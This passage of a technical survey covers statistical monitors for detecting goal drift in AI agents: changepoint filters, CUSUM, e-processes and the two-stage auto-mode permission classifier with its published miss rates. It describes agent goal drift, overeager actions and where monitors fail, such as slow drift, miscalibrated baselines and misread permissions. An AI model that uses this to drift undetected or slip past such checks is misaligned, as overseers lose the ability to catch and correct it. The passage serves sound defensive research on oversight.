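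The benefit of leaving the new rate unspecified is clearest when a specific guess would be wrong. Suppose an undrifted agent is known to make 10% cheap picks, and 12 of the 48 orders since a possible change were cheap. If the monitor's only alternative is a 60% rate, the odds are about 2,200 to 1 against drift. If the alternative is "some unknown rate", the same orders favour a change by 13 to 1. With the correct rate of 25% as the alternative, they would favour it by 84 to 1. Not knowing the new objective therefore weakens the evidence by a factor of about six, but the evidence still favours a change.

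The method detects any kind of change. If the agent became stricter about emissions and stopped making cheap picks, the run length would eventually drop too, so the monitor has to check the estimated rate in the new run before it reports drift. Once a run has lasted long enough after a drift, the method also treats the drifted behaviour as normal. The monitor should therefore track the probability that the current run began after somebody last checked the agent, because this probability stays high after an undetected change.

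*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* also assumes that each new run is unrelated to the previous one. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) calls the approach "runlength with prior reset", because the model starts again from its prior after each change. This assumption fits an agent that suddenly switches goals better than one that gives slightly more weight to cost each week.

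Adams and MacKay applied the method to an oil-industry well log, daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters. In the well log, drops in run length corresponded well with visible jumps in the average. The paper shows such matches in plots but does not report detection rates or false alarms.

### The cost of tracking every run length

Each observation adds one possible run length, so the work per step grows in proportion to the length of the record. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely run lengths once their total probability falls below a small threshold such as 0.0001. The average work per step then depends on how long runs usually last. For counts of cheap picks, even thousands of run lengths take very little computation. The amount of computation would matter if each run length needed its own inverse planner to predict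 the agent's next action.

Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026), in *Bagel*, keep the cost per step constant by merging candidates instead of discarding them. Their algorithm considers at most one change in each monitoring period, which suits a value monitor because an operator would step in after the first alarm. It keeps up to M groups of neighbouring change times. When there are too many groups, it merges the neighbouring pair for which

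w_i × TV(f_i, f_{i+1})

is smallest, where w_i is the probability of group i, f_i is its belief about behaviour after the change, and TV is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two distributions differ. Two groups that make the same predictions can therefore merge even if both are probable. Discarding by probability alone can go wrong, because a change time that looks unlikely now may turn out to be the best explanation later.

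In one simulation, the average of a stream of numbers shifted after 1,000 observations. Yang and colleagues' merging method, limited to 50 groups, detected the shift after an average of 282 further observations, the same as the exact calculation. Discarding all but the 50 most probable change times took 306. The share of trials with a false alarm or no alarm was 4% for merging and 8% for discarding. The methods differed much more in how well they dated the change. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap with the exact method's 95% range of dates, merging scored 0.90 and discarding 0.14. Either method could therefore suit an operator who only wants an alarm, but there is good reason to merge if the operator also wants to know which orders to review.

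Yang and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a week of language-model traffic from Microsoft's Azure service. It found three changes in the number of tokens generated per request, raising alarms 35 minutes, about 23 hours and 100 minutes after the estimated times of the changes. The data had no labels to check these results against, and they describe workload, not behaviour. The algorithm assumes normally distributed measurements, so it would suit a stream of probe scores better than a record of yes-or-no picks.

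### Agents that switch between several goals

Changepoint detection identifies when behaviour changed but not which objective explains the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning with switching intentions is designed to infer both by estimating several reward functions and assigning each action to one of them.

Allowing the objective to change makes it harder to infer. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the result that if rewards may change at every step, infinitely many reward sequences explain any given behaviour exactly. For example, one could explain every cheap purchase by saying that the purchasing agent cared about cost for that order only. Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the explanation with the fewest switches, much as a low hazard rate favours few changes. Their algorithm finds it exactly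 and efficiently, but works backwards from the end of the record, which a live monitor doesn't have. It extends each period back until no single reward fits, then begins another.

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM), assume that each action follows the softmax rule for one of K reward functions. A small recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, gives each intention a weight. The probability that action a in situation s came from intention k is

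P(k) = f_k × π_k(a | s) / Σ_j f_j × π_j(a | s),

where f_k is the network's weight and π_k(a | s) is the probability of the action under intention k. This has the same form as the filter's update, with the network in place of a fixed hazard rate. The network can learn, for example, that an agent becomes more likely to give up after repeated setbacks. A simple Markov chain cannot represent this, because its chance of switching depends only on the current intention.

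Sheng and colleagues fit the model by alternating between two stages. First, they use the current rewards and network to calculate the probability of each intention at each step. Then they retrain the network to predict those probabilities and re-estimate each reward function, weighting each action by the probability that it belongs to that intention. They prove that the rewards can be estimated separately without approximation, which keeps the fitting fast. Fitting the maze data below took about five minutes on a laptop.

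The first test of PRISM used 1,024 simulated journeys across a five-by-five grid, in which an agent became more likely to abandon its goal each time it hit a barrier. PRISM predicted held-out actions best, and its belief switched sharply after repeated collisions. The paper also states that PRISM recovered the value of each situation most accurately under both intentions, but its results contradict this for the original goal, where a method with a single fixed reward had an error of 2.06 and PRISM had an error of 2.40. PRISM's error was lower for the abandoned-goal intention, at 5.60 against 6.74.

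The main test used recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a dark maze with 127 locations for seven hours. Water was available at one location, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM found patterns that the researchers identified as seeking water, going home and exploring. Its average log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, an earlier method that represents history with a fixed window. If these are averages per step, which seems likely given their size, PRISM gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52% and SWIRL gave it 48%.

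That comparison may make PRISM look better than it is. In the maze experiments, the network's input at each step included the action the mouse had just taken, so the network could already favour the intention that best explained that action. When the formula then multiplied by the action's probability, it would count the same evidence twice. A monitor built this way should give the network only the earlier actions.

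The third dataset, BridgeData V2, records people steering a robot arm. Sheng and colleagues grouped the camera images into 2,048 states and the movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, the segments looked like approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. Predictions kept improving up to six intentions, the most they tried, but with five or more the segments became too short to name. The choice of how many intentions to use therefore depends partly on what people find easy to interpret. For the purchasing agent, a model with too many intentions might split "prefers low emissions" into one intention for steel and another for packaging, and report a change of objective whenever the agent moved between them.

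Sheng and colleagues say that PRISM works on complete recordings and cannot monitor intentions in real time. Fitting the rewards and the network requires whole trajectories. When HIQL, an earlier method based on a Markov chain, assigns intentions, its forward–backward calculation also uses later actions to revise the probabilities at earlier steps. In the recurrent version of PRISM, however, the formula for P(k) uses only the current and earlier steps. An operator could in principle fit the model to recorded runs and then apply the formula to new ones as they happen, although the paper does not test this. The researchers instead propose adding explicit switching probabilities, so that the model can filter like a hidden Markov model. In preliminary tests, that version predicted behaviour about as well but produced rewards that were harder to interpret.

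### The closest test on language models

*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* applies a two-state filter to language models as they reason through maths problems. The method, Sequential Bayesian Belief Tracking (SBBT), uses the reasoning written so far to estimate whether the final answer will be correct. Its hidden states are "high reliability" and "low reliability", with a fixed probability of switching from each state to the other.

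The researchers compared several kinds of evidence. Some were single numbers, such as the model's uncertainty about its next word. Others had more structure. A simple program looked for words that suggest checking ("verify"), correction ("wait") or doubt ("maybe"), and another method sorted the model's activations into clusters. To estimate the likelihoods, the researchers gave every part of a solution the label of its final answer. A sound first paragraph therefore counted as low-reliability evidence if the model made a mistake later.

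The evaluation used AUROC to judge the ranking of solutions and the Brier score to judge the probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A monitor can improve one measure without improving the other. For example, halving every probability changes the Brier score but leaves the ranking the same.

| Problems and model | AUROC gain from single scores | AUROC gain from words | AUROC gain from activation clusters | Change in Brier score, single scores |
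|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 level 1, 1.5B | −0.004 | +0.031 | +0.101 | −0.026 |
| MATH-500 level 5, 7B | +0.017 | +0.110 | +0.062 | −0.156 |
| GSM8K, 7B | −0.007 | +0.056 | +0.077 | −0.010 |
| RIMO-N, DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | −0.043 | +0.030 | +0.054 | −0.163 |
| AIME 2025, 14B | −0.107 | −0.004 | −0.029 | −0.182 |
| MATH-500 level 5, Qwen3-14B | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.023 | −0.123 |

The AUROC gains are measured against the best simpler method, and the Brier changes against a moving average of the scores. Filtering single scores improved the Brier score in all nine settings but improved the ranking in only one. The improvement in the probabilities was less clear against a stronger baseline that recalibrated the latest score.

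Structured evidence did better. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, word patterns gained 0.110, which fell to 0.069 when the comparison included a classifier trained on similar features. On the easiest problems, measures of how activations changed over time gained 0.136. No kind of evidence beat the simpler methods on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, or for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500.

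A gain for the whole system could come from the evidence rather than from updating a belief over time. To separate the two, the researchers compared the filter with a version that used the same evidence from the end of the solution but no earlier steps. The filter's AUROC was higher in six of eight comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.20, and lower in the other two. Only one of the eight 95% confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero. These results weakly support the idea that filtering itself improves the ranking.

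The belief also became useful late in the reasoning. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, its AUROC was 0.50 after 5% of the reasoning, 0.59 after 25% and 0.79 at the end. In another check, the researchers stopped solutions partway, had the model finish each one four times, and counted how often it succeeded. The belief had a better Brier score than the raw score on all three sets of problems, but its correlation with the success rate was only between −0.11 and 0.15, so it was a poor estimate of how well a solution was going at that point.

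SBBT tracks correctness rather than an agent's objective, so a purchasing agent that reasoned faultlessly about how to minimise cost would look highly reliable. A comparable test for values would need runs in which the researchers know at which step the objective changed, and would have to measure how soon afterwards the belief moved.

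## Deciding when to raise an alarm

The two-state filter updates the probability of drift after every order, but the operator still has to decide how high that probability must be to trigger an alarm. Each update could trigger a false alarm, so a threshold that looks strict for a single order can be far too loose for a run of thousands. Statisticians have developed several rules for when to raise an alarm, which differ in their guarantees about false alarms and in how quickly they detect drift.

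### Repeating a significance test

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting a difference that isn't there, if the analyst runs it only once. If an operator runs it separately on each new batch of orders, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after 14 batches and 95% after 60. The rule that flags four or more cheap picks in ten has a false-positive rate of only 1.3% per batch, but an agent that hasn't drifted still has a 50% chance of triggering it within 540 orders.

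Testing the whole record again after each batch slows this growth, because successive tests share most of their data. The chance of a false alarm is about 19% after ten tests and 37% after 100. It keeps rising because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, random variation in a growing record will eventually exceed any fixed significance threshold. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare such repeated testing to p-hacking, in which a researcher repeats an analysis until something looks significant.

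Singh (2026) measured false alarms under continuous use in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference. Singh ran five common drift detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on a standard dataset of personal and income information. In one experiment, each day's batch came from the same distribution as the reference data, so every alarm was false. In another, Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years. The table shows each detector's average number of days with a false alarm and how often it flagged the days with the largest shift.

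| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 | Drift days flagged, batches of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Classifier that separates new data from old | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
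| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |

The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of records in each of ten bins, and many companies treat any value above 0.2 as drift. Even without drift, PSI averages about 0.18 with 50 records and about 0.045 with 200, so the same cut-off gives more false alarms on small batches. The maximum mean discrepancy had the fewest false alarms at most batch sizes, but it never detected the drift.

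The last three detectors in the table are significance tests at the 5% level. They raised false alarms on fewer than the 1.5 days in 30 that this level allows, so the experiment does not show that such tests quickly overwhelm an operator. But 0.2 days a month is still two or three false alarms a year, and the figure is imprecise because it comes from a single alarm in 150 simulated days.

Singh also tried a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Singh reports that this substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results are identical with and without it. An operator also can't use this correction on a monitor with no planned end date, because the total number of tests is unknown.

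### Shiryaev's rule

The two-state filter already uses Shiryaev's rule, which raises an alarm when the probability that drift has begun passes a chosen level. If the filter's model is right, including its hazard rate, no other rule has a shorter average delay for the same probability of a false alarm, a classical result that Itkin (2026) restates in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*.

The alarm level also limits the share of alarms that are false. If the monitor's probabilities are correct, an alarm raised at a 90% probability of drift has at most a 10% chance of being false. The filter with a hazard rate of 1% and an alarm level of 50% raises a false alarm about every 210 orders. If drift begins about once in 100 orders, as the hazard rate assumes, about a third of the alarms will be false, which is within the 50% limit. The guarantee fails if the hazard rate is wrong. If drift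 begins only once in 10,000 orders, about 98% of the alarms will be false.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, needs no hazard rate. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + log LR_t),

where LR_t is the likelihood ratio of the latest observation. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

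With natural logarithms, a cheap pick adds 1.79 to the purchasing agent's total and a low-emission pick subtracts 0.81. After 100 low-emission picks, a plain sum would be −81, but CUSUM would be zero. CUSUM would then pass a threshold of 9.2 after six cheap picks in a row.

CUSUM controls the average run length, the mean number of steps between false alarms when nothing has changed. With a threshold of b, the average run length is at least e^b, so a threshold of 9.2 guarantees an average of about 10,000 orders between false alarms. Even with that average, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% in the first 1,000 orders and 63% in the first 10,000, and one will happen eventually.

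Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, summarise what makes CUSUM attractive. If the behaviour before and after the change is known, no rule with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. They also describe a close relative, the Shiryaev–Roberts rule:

R_t = LR_t × (R_(t−1) + 1).

This formula is the limit of the two-state filter's odds divided by its hazard rate, as that rate approaches zero.

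### Delay against run length

After the purchasing agent drifts, each order adds on average

D = 0.6 × log 6 + 0.4 × log(4/9) = 0.75

to the CUSUM total. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily observations distinguish the drifted agent from the undrifted one. The average delay is therefore roughly

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D.

This ignores overshoot, which is how far the last pick carries the total past the threshold. Gary Lorden proved that no rule can do substantially better than this when the average run length is long, and Itkin uses his theorem as a benchmark.

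| Cheap picks after drift | Low-emission picks after drift | D | Delay, at least 10,000 orders between false alarms | Delay, at least 1,000,000 orders between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.75 | about 12 | about 18 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.092 | about 100 | about 150 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.044 | about 207 | about 311 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer delays detection by only about six orders for an agent that has switched to minimising cost, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of orders between false alarms. The size of the drift affects the delay much more. If low-emission picks fall only from 90% to 80%, detection takes 207 orders, about 17 times as long as for the full switch. That is about a month's work for an agent that places ten orders a working day. When drift is small, halving its size roughly quadruples the delay.

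Overshoot adds little to the average delay. Gauthier and colleagues bound the delay by adding the largest possible contribution of a single action to the threshold before dividing by D. For the full switch, this gives an average delay of at most about 15 orders, compared with 12 without the overshoot term.

An error in the baseline is more serious. Suppose the operator assumes that an undrifted agent makes cheap picks in 10% of orders, but the true rate is 15%. A trial with 20 cheap picks in 200 orders can't rule this out. The average interval between false alarms would then fall from 10,000 orders to about 550, according to Itkin's approximation for the run length of a CUSUM whose scores are not the true log-likelihood ratios.

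### E-processes and late changes

An e-process is a running measure of the evidence that an agent has drifted. If the agent has not drifted, the expected value of this measure never exceeds 1, whatever rule the operator uses to decide when to stop. The measure behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against "no drift" at fair odds. For the purchasing agent, each pick multiplies the wealth by that pick's likelihood ratio. If the agent has not drifted, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to profit.

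Ville's inequality guarantees that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. An operator who accepts a 1% chance of ever having a false alarm should therefore set the alarm to go off when the wealth reaches 100. The 1% limit holds however long the run lasts, even if the operator checks the result after every order. Xie recommends such "anytime-valid" reasoning for language models because people query them repeatedly and use their outputs selectively.

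The guarantee makes late changes harder to detect, because the gambler's wealth, like the fixed-goal posterior, still reflects all the earlier evidence against drift. If the agent drifts after 100 orders, the gambler typically needs about 80 more orders to win back the losses and reach a wealth of 100. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its total fall below zero.

The gambler can do better by dividing the initial stake among all possible starting times for drift. For example, the gambler could bet a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) on drift that begins at order k, since these fractions add up to 1, and hold each part until its order arrives. Late changes still take longer to detect, because a fixed 1% chance of a false alarm has to cover the whole run, which leaves less for each order as the number of orders grows.

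An e-detector starts a new e-process at every step, each with an initial value of 1, and adds them together. While the agent has not drifted, the expected total can be as large as the number of steps so far. If the alarm goes off at a total of 10,000, the average number of steps before a false alarm is at least 10,000. Like CUSUM, the e-detector therefore controls the average run length but does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. In return, its delay in detecting drift need not grow with the length of the run. With exact pick rates, adding the e-processes gives the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, and using only the largest gives CUSUM.

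| Rule | Guarantee | Delay if drift begins at order 1 | At order 101 | At order 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process with a single stake | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | about 6 | about 80 | about 740 |
| E-process with a divided stake | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | about 7 | about 18 | about 25 |
| CUSUM, threshold 9.2 | At least 10,000 orders between false alarms, on average | about 12 | about 12 | about 12 |

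These figures assume that the agent switches fully to minimising cost after a typical record, and they again ignore overshoot. An e-process suits a short task with a definite end, where one false alarm would be a serious problem. For an agent that works for months, an e-detector or CUSUM is usually more practical.

### When the rates are uncertain

Shin and colleagues designed e-detectors for cases where nobody knows the exact distributions. If the operator knows only that an agent that hasn't drifted makes cheap picks at most 15% of the time, the monitor can use multipliers of 4 for a cheap pick and 0.47 for a low-emission one. The average multiplier is 1 when the rate of cheap picks is 15% and less than 1 when it is lower, so the run-length guarantee holds at all of these rates. The average delay in detecting the full switch rises from about 12 orders to about 17.

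The agent's behaviour after drift can also be uncertain. An average of several e-detectors is still an e-detector, so the monitor can run one for each rate it should detect and average them. With three e-detectors, for cheap-pick rates of 20%, 25% and 60%, the average reaches 10,000 by the time any one of them reaches 30,000. Averaging adds about 1.5 orders to the delay for a full switch and about 25 orders for the smallest drift. According to the survey *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of e-detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between normal and changed behaviour.

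In one example, Shin and colleagues tracked the points margin in games played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that the margin never exceeded 80 points in either direction and that its average had been at most −1. The e-detector, set to guarantee an average of 1,000 games between false alarms, detected an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

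The guarantees hold even when observations depend on each other, provided the bet is fair after every possible history. If a misread price list raises the chance of a cheap pick from 10% to 30% for an agent whose values haven't drifted, the bet is no longer fair, because the average multiplier for that choice is 2.1 instead of 1.

### E-valuator

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) tested a sequential alarm on language-model agents. A verifier, such as another language model, scores the agent's work after each step. The monitor then compares how probable the scores so far are in runs that end with a wrong answer with how probable they are in runs that end with a correct one. A false alarm is an alarm during a run that would have ended correctly.

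The true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers estimate their ratio with a logistic regression at each step. The estimated ratio may not be a fair bet, so raising an alarm when it reaches 1/α could produce more false alarms than intended. They therefore use a separate set of successful runs to set the threshold. They record the highest estimated ratio in each run and choose a threshold that few successful runs would exceed, allowing for the sample size. With the paper's settings, limiting false alarms to 5% of successful runs requires at least 116 successful runs, and limiting them to 1% requires at least 765. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

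The researchers tested two tool-using agents and a reasoning model on six sets of mathematics problems and general questions. They used 20% of each set for calibration and averaged the results over 50 random splits. E-valuator kept the false-alarm rate below the chosen limit on every dataset. On HotpotQA, with a limit of 40%, it stopped 78% of unsuccessful runs and 31% of successful ones. Relying on the verifier's raw scores stopped 84% of unsuccessful runs but also 60% of successful ones. A version of the 1/α threshold stopped 84% and 41%, respectively. Few operators would accept a limit as high as 40%, but the comparison shows that calibration can control false alarms without losing many detections.

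E-valuator predicts wrong answers, not changes of objective. It also trains a separate classifier for each step, so the calibration runs must be as long as the runs it will monitor. Such runs are easy to collect for mathematics problems but difficult for a purchasing agent that places orders for months. An operator could use the same threshold method with labelled runs of drifted and undrifted agents, provided the live orders resembled those in the calibration set.

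### The onset of hallucination

Itkin's study is closer to the drift problem because the change happens partway through a text. It used RAGTruth, a collection of language-model texts in which people had marked unsupported claims. Of the 2,700 test texts, 943 contained hallucinations. The monitor used 33 features for each token, including the model's token probabilities, and Itkin measured how many tokens passed between the first hallucinated token and the alarm.

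Itkin estimated the divergence between the features of faithful and hallucinated tokens at about 3.5. With an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, Lorden's bound gives a minimum detection delay of log(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens, and all the real detectors were far slower than this.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
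| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent neural network, threshold on its output | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent neural network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The delays exclude every onset that a detector missed. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the text, the average was 56 to 66 tokens. The detectors were also allowed many false alarms. A text has about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were evenly spread, about 70% of texts without a hallucination would have one. Random alarms at that rate would also follow some onsets, so the short delays are better evidence of skill than the share of onsets caught.

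Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from better scores for individual tokens. The nonlinear classifier cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM cut it by another 4.5. Replacing that classifier with a recurrent network cut it by a further 1.9, which was within the margin of error.

Itkin attributes much of the remaining gap to the learned score, which captured only 0.78 of the estimated 3.5 units of information per token. Rescaling the score made no difference, and adding informative features did not help the trained detector. Similarly, if a value monitor has a weak probe whose score captures a quarter of the available information, detection will take about four times as long, whatever alarm rule the operator chooses.

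### CUSUM on agent telemetry

Dubey applied CUSUM to records of each agent step, including its text, tool calls and uncertainty about tokens. The study covered 2,823 runs with three agent frameworks, three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simple neural network learned from healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements. CUSUM added up the prediction errors after subtracting a fixed allowance for normal variation.

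These errors are not log-likelihood ratios, so the run-length formula does not apply. Dubey instead set the threshold so that the highest CUSUM value exceeded it in only 5% of a set of healthy runs. The false-alarm rate in use was sometimes higher. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures but flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs, or 17%.

The monitor caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal drift in four of the five collections of runs that contained it. Every monitor that relied on surprise at individual steps missed slow goal drift. CUSUM can accumulate small changes, but only if they affect the score.

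The thresholds did not transfer between models. A monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5 and used on Llama 3.1, with the same tasks and tools, had an AUROC of 0.53 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs increased its AUROC to 0.89.

Detection also depended on how many steps remained after a failure began. On AFTraj-2K, a set of agent runs from another project, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.75 but caught only 4.8% of failures at its 5% false-alarm setting. In that set, 61% of failures ended within three steps of onset, which left CUSUM few steps to accumulate evidence. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught all 21 goal-drift cases in a labelled sample and wrongly flagged about 5% of healthy cases. A judge's verdict could be a better input to CUSUM for goal drift, as long as the judge itself doesn't drift.

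### Testing whether actions still fit

An operator can also test whether an agent's actions still fit a declared strategy, without inferring a new goal. Gauthier and colleagues do this by multiplying likelihood ratios that compare an alternative strategy with the declared one. If the alternative is unknown, the monitor averages this product over many candidate strategies. Raising an alarm when the result reaches 1/α keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm for a single agent at or below α.

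For the purchasing agent, the monitor could give equal weight to every possible rate of cheap picks, as in the changepoint example. Six cheap picks in the first ten orders would then give a value of 660, compared with 1,820 for a monitor given the drifted rate of 60%. Both values are well above a threshold of 100.

The researchers tested the method in two simulated games. In grid soccer, an attacker mixed a cautious strategy into the declared one. In a predator–prey game, the monitor was not given the strength of the predator's preference for chasing its prey over moving at random. In both games, the detection time grew in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the new strategy's share of the mix. This matches the purchasing calculation, in which small drift takes much longer to detect.

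Another of their tests uses payoffs instead of choice probabilities. It compares the payoff of each action with what another available action would have earned, and the evidence of drift grows when the agent repeatedly passes up the better option. An operator could use emissions as the payoff and compare the two offers on each order. The payoff would also have to account for stock and delivery dates, or the test would count justified choices of the cheaper offer as evidence of drift.

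Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, allow the declared model to give a range of probabilities. In their example, an agent moving through a windy grid should reach the intended square 65% to 85% of the time. A bet that multiplies the monitor's wealth by 1.1 when the agent reaches the square and by 0.4 when it misses has an average multiplier of at most 0.995 anywhere in that range. If wind raises the true rate to 95% for moves to the right, the wealth grows by about 4.5% per such move and reaches 100 times its starting value after about 103 of them.

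The choice of features determines what such a monitor can detect. If 10% of the purchasing agent's picks are still cheap ones, but these are now all on steel orders, a monitor that tracks only the overall rate will miss the change. Kurečka and colleagues' method can include features such as the type of product and learn which bets reveal a mismatch. In 925 tests across 23 simulated environments, it generally detected mismatches sooner than earlier monitors did, and adding features greatly reduced the number of mismatches it missed.

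A test of fit can detect objectives that nobody listed, such as a preference for one supplier. It can also raise an alarm when a broken agent picks at random, or when the head of purchasing has authorised a change that the declared model doesn't include.

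## Choosing a threshold and budgeting for false alarms

The operator has to choose a threshold for each of these rules, such as a 50% belief for the two-state filter or 9.2 for CUSUM. The best choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is, how common drift is and how many alarms people have time to review.

### What each error costs

Suppose a false alarm costs c_false, a missed case of drift costs c_miss, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of drift is p, raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × c_false on average, and staying silent costs p × c_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

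p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss).

If a needless review costs 1 unit and missed drift costs 50, the operator should act when the probability of drift exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Charles Elkan set out this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Expressed as odds, the threshold is c_false to c_miss, here 1 to 50. The two forms are easy to confuse. An example in the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn has costs of 1 and 5 and gives the threshold as 1/5, which is the threshold for the odds. The threshold for the probability is 1/6. The rule also depends on calibrated probabilities and representative data, as the same example notes. The purchasing monitor's belief is calibrated only if its hazard rate and pick rates are right.

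For batches of ten orders, the cost rule gives the threshold of four cheap picks if 1% of batches come from a drifted agent. Three cheap picks then imply a 0.7% probability of drift and four imply 9%, so the 2% threshold falls between them. If only 0.1% of batches come from a drifted agent, four cheap picks imply a probability of just 1%, and the operator should wait for five.

The rule assumes the operator has to decide now. With the two-state filter, a single cheap pick raises the belief to 10%, so a 2% threshold would produce a false alarm every ten orders. But the operator can often wait for another order. If missed drift causes a loss of 50 units because it goes unnoticed for a month, or 200 orders, one more order from a drifted agent adds only 0.25 units. Waiting can be worthwhile at any belief below 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%.

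The best alarm threshold depends on the delay and false-alarm rate at each level. Suppose drift begins about once in 100 orders. Raising an alarm at every cheap pick loses about 10.4 units per 100 orders, almost all of it from false alarms. Raising one when the belief that the agent has drifted reaches 50% loses about 1.8 units, and waiting until it reaches 91% loses about 2.1, so the exact threshold matters little within that range. Waiting makes no sense for an irreversible action such as deleting a database, because a miss does its full damage immediately.

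### What review capacity permits

The table applies three batch rules to 10,000 batches, 100 of them from drifted agents, with the same costs of 1 and 50.

| Cheap picks needed for an alarm | False alarms | Drifted batches missed | Total alarms to review | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 695 | 1.2 | 794 | 756 |
| 4 or more | 127 | 5.5 | 221 | 401 |
| 5 or more | 16 | 16.6 | 100 | 847 |

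If the reviewers only have time for 100 alarms, the operator has to use the last rule, which misses three times as many drifted batches as the rule whose errors do the least total harm. Ignoring batches with four cheap picks makes sense only if missing a drifted batch is less than about ten times as bad as a needless review. If it is 50 times as bad, another 121 reviews would cut the total harm from errors by more than half.

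A monitor that checks individual actions needs a much lower false-positive rate. If a team can review 20 alarms a day and its agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, the rate has to stay at or below 0.2%.

### Two-stage review in auto mode

Auto mode, the permission system in Anthropic's coding agent, is the main deployed example with published error rates. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit project files without a check. A classifier checks all other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, in two stages. In the first stage, it gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the same model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

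Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Real tool calls wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real overeager actions, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, and Anthropic does not explain why.)

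These rates imply that the reasoning stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions and about 11% of the dangerous actions that the quick check would have blocked. The likelihood ratio is 11 for a block from the quick check and about 208 for a block from both stages.

Even with a ratio of 208, most blocks are false alarms if dangerous calls are rare. The full system's precision is about 17% if one call in 1,000 is dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 is. Anthropic does not report how common dangerous calls are, so the real precision is unknown.

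Low precision is tolerable here because a false block does little harm. The agent gets the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way to do the task. In 1,000 calls with one dangerous action, the reasoning stage prevents about 81 false blocks and adds about 0.1 misses, so it is worth using unless a miss does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. Losing a production database could easily be worse than 780 retries. But each false block would do more harm at the 8.5% rate expected without the reasoning stage. A session with 200 checked calls would have about 17 false blocks, and Claude Code stops and turns to the user after 20 blocks, or after three in a row.

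Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Changing the classifier's instructions did not fix this without making something else worse. A value monitor would have the same difficulty with a vague message from the head of purchasing about keeping costs down.

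### Human approvers and ambiguous permissions

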